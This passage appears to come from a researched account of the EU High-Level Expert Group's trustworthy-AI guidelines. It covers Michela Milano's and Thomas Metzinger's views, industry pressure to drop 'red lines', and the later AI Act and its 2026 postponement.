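| Societal and environmental well-being | Developers consider society, the environment and future generations |
| Accountability | Auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can seek redress |

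Organisations tested the questions between June and December 2019. More than 350 participants took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The HLEG presented the final list on 17 July 2020, and using it was optional. Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) noted that organisations could add to the list or ignore parts of it, and that no certification scheme yet allowed companies to show that they had followed it.

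### EurAI's part

Nozha Boujemaa led the work on the guidelines, but O'Sullivan shared responsibility for them as a member of the group. The web version of the assessment list, the AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, is on the website of Insight, an Irish research centre whose Cork branch he directed. These connections do not make the guidelines a EurAI document.

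The experts disagreed widely on some basic questions at an early HLEG workshop. O'Sullivan and Boujemaa explained the planned structure of the group's two reports, and discussions followed. Some participants preferred "trustworthy" to "trusted", because developers have to earn trust by demonstrating good results. Some thought that Europe needed no new regulation, while others wanted the group to look for gaps in existing law. The European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018) does not attribute these views to individuals, so they are not evidence of O'Sullivan's own views, let alone EurAI's.

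There is no clear evidence that EurAI stated its own view at a General Assembly or in a reply to the Commission's White Paper of February 2020, which set out options for regulating AI, though a statement may exist. The human-centric theme of ECAI 2020 was a conference slogan and did not commit the member societies to any policy.

The nearest thing to a EurAI position is the SRIDA, the joint research agenda of September 2020. The SRIDA treated trust partly as a research problem. It also listed regulation among its areas for investment, alongside support for innovation, so regulation was part of its plan for getting AI into use. The agenda was a compromise among five organisations, so it does not show what EurAI would have said alone.

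### Milano's reasons

Milano explained her views in *Towards trustworthy AI and an autonomous Europe*, an interview for the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) published on 13 October 2020. The interview calls her EurAI's deputy president, weeks after the date EurAI gives for electing a new board. This gives some support to the January 2021 end date in her CV, although FCAI may have used an old biography.

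Her main technical concern was that many AI systems "simply work" without anyone fully understanding why. She wanted researchers to build systems that people can understand and that use human experts' knowledge. This is close to her own research on systems that support experts rather than replace them. She also pointed out that a system can easily find that two things occur together, but showing that one causes the other is much harder.

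Her other argument was economic. Europe had strong universities and a good mix of companies, but it invested too little, and American firms bought its successful start-ups. She thought an approach based on ethical principles would set Europe apart from the US and China, which had invested far more. Privacy was her main example. She told FCAI that in China privacy "is not considered important at all". That was an overstatement, because China's 2017 cybersecurity law already had rules on personal data. The country adopted a general data protection law in 2021.

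Milano was less certain about how to put ethics into a machine. She gave the example of a driverless car making a decision that affects people's lives, and said that moral rules differ around the world. In FCAI's paraphrase, East Asians may put the elderly first, while Europeans put children first. The interview cites no study for this broad claim. The problem is still real, because a programmer who has to choose a rule cannot satisfy people who disagree about it.

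The interview also includes the more optimistic suggestion that a machine can be more rational than a person because it processes information fast enough to reason where people rely on instinct. This fits poorly with these concerns, because speed does not help if the system has learned a misleading correlation, which is the problem Milano had just described.

She returned to the question of modelling ethics in a later talk about planning an evacuation before a flood. In her slides (Milano 2023, *Intelligenza Artificiale*), she combined data on roads, traffic and population with a simulation of the arriving water to plan the evacuation. The plan also had to allow for panic, indecision and selfishness, and for ethical factors such as fairness, safety and privacy. She then asked whether ethics is universal and whether its principles are defined well enough to model. These questions are practical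 ones in optimization, because a computer can only apply a principle that someone has turned into a condition or a goal.

Milano has said less about whether the law should enforce such principles. In the slides for her Montréal talk in September 2019, she quoted a promise by Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, to propose legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within 100 days of taking office, but did not give her own opinion of the promise.

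Milano also belonged to an expert group that advised Italy's ministry of economic development (MISE), according to the biography for her talk *Intelligenza Artificiale*. The group's report, MISE's *Proposte per una strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2019), begins with AI's "enormous potential", which it says needs a direction, and then has a section on the risks. This balance is similar to Milano's own, but the report is weak evidence of her personal views because the whole group produced it.

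### Did industry weaken the guidelines?

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who helped write the guidelines as a member of the HLEG, is their best-known critic. He argued that companies had removed the firmest parts and that voluntary principles could not replace law.

The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms at the retailer Zalando, to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines*, an article on AlgorithmWatch's website, that industry representatives then pressed the group to drop the term, and that the final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Several of these uses remained only as concerns,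 among which Smuha mentions covert AI, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons.

Industry had enough members to influence the text. Klöver and Fanta count 26 representatives of industry and its lobby groups, half of the members, and only four experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, another member, also said that industry had played down the risks. She named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, as a leading opponent of the red lines. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. The account therefore comes mostly from people who lost the argument, although it is easy to check that the words are missing from the text.

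Industry influence does not explain every deletion. Metzinger also wanted a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems becoming conscious or escaping human control. The strongest opposition Klöver and Fanta report came from two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. Comments in the public consultation also contradicted each other on whether to cover artificial general intelligence, according to Smuha. The experts reduced the subject to a footnote, which looks more like a compromise between researchers than a victory for companies.

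Metzinger also called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only people can deserve trust. In article excerpts published in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he warned that an untrustworthy company or government could use reliable AI to behave unethically more effectively. The guidelines partly avoid this problem because, as Smuha explains, they also require the people and processes behind an AI system to be lawful, ethical and robust. The name "trustworthy AI" is still misleading if buyers take it as a guarantee about a machine.

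The group's defenders largely agreed with him that the guidelines lacked legal force. Smuha accepted that they were "by nature" voluntary, and said that the group had added practical questions to keep the guidelines from becoming an empty publicity exercise. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) stated that the guidelines were not meant to replace or discourage regulation. The policy recommendations, the half of the work that O'Sullivan led, covered regulation.

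Despite his criticism, Metzinger thought the guidelines were the best in the world on their subject. In an interview with the German higher education magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021), he called the basic European idea exactly right. He said Europe had already lost parts of the technology race, but ethical trustworthiness could be its selling point. Milano had made much the same argument the year before. They differed mainly in emphasis, with Milano discussing the research needed to build trustworthy systems and Metzinger discussing who would make companies comply.

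### From guidelines to law

The Commission published its White Paper on 19 February 2020, within von der Leyen's first 100 days, but it was a discussion paper, not the legislation she had promised. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the HLEG, welcomed its proposal to check AI systems before companies could sell them in Europe. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, they objected that the checks would apply only in "high-risk" sectors. A system outside those sectors could escape the checks and still do harm, perhaps through an unexpected use.

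They also complained that the Commission had mostly ignored the HLEG's detailed proposals, including a recommendation from the policy and investment side of the work to create 720 professorships in AI ethics. O'Sullivan's senior position in the group therefore did not guarantee that the Commission would follow its advice.

The Commission proposed a binding law, the AI Act, in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The Act's preamble cites the seven requirements as non-binding principles. Its binding rules for high-risk systems cover several of the same subjects, including human oversight, robustness, data quality and transparency. The law also deals with most of Metzinger's red lines:

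| Proposed red line | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which does not apply to military AI |
| Scoring of citizens | Ban on social scoring |
| Identification by facial recognition | Partial ban, with exceptions for the police |
| AI systems that conceal what they are | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |

Metzinger was right that voluntary guidelines were not enough, and the EU in effect conceded this by passing the Act. The guidelines did not prevent regulation, and they gave lawmakers a list of subjects to regulate. It is less clear whether they delayed it. Klöver and Fanta report that the HLEG suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines, but the HLEG was an advisory group, and this was not a pause in the Commission's legislative work.

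The Act is still only partly in force. DLA Piper's *Diritto intelligente* (2026) warned in June that very few organisations had working systems for complying with the Act's transparency duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Companies will have had the HLEG's voluntary guidelines for more than eight years before the main binding duties begin.

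### Milano's later statements

Milano clearly supported binding rules in November 2023, almost three years after leaving EurAI. She signed the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, an open letter asking the Italian government to support clear rules for generative AI models in the AI Act, which was then in its final negotiations. The other signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence. Milano listed her university and research positions with her signature and did not mention EurAI.

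The signatories argued that voluntary codes of conduct were "not sufficient", as experience had amply shown. Their main argument was that if the law did not cover the large models, most of them made outside Europe, the burden of complying would fall on small European companies, which would have to answer for products built on models they could not inspect or control. The signatories also mentioned disinformation, unpredictable errors and risks to democracy, science and work. It was a joint letter, but by signing it Milano sided with Metzinger on whether voluntary rules are enough.

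Her work since then has concentrated on how to comply. According to her CV, Milano was a guest editor of a 2024 issue of ACM Computing Surveys on trustworthy AI, and of a planned issue of another journal on fairness and bias. At the Fondazione Bruno Kessler she started an "AI Compliance Mission", which she said came from the need to turn legal and ethical obligations into "concrete technical requirements". According to FBK (2025), researchers there measure qualities such as fairness and robustness and look for ways to correct bias, for example in systems that match people with jobs. This work returns to her earlier question about modelling ethical principles, though someone still has to decide what counts as fair in order to measure it.

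In May 2026 Milano called for AI regulation to be simpler and "less burdensome", so that more companies would adopt AI. The 2023 open letter had also asked for rules that were both light and clear. In the same comments to FBK (2026), she said that large American technology companies often treated fines as a predictable expense, because paying them cost less than full compliance. Simpler rules would help smaller companies but would do little to deter a company that already budgets for fines. Milano proposed no specific remedy, saying only that "we will need tools".
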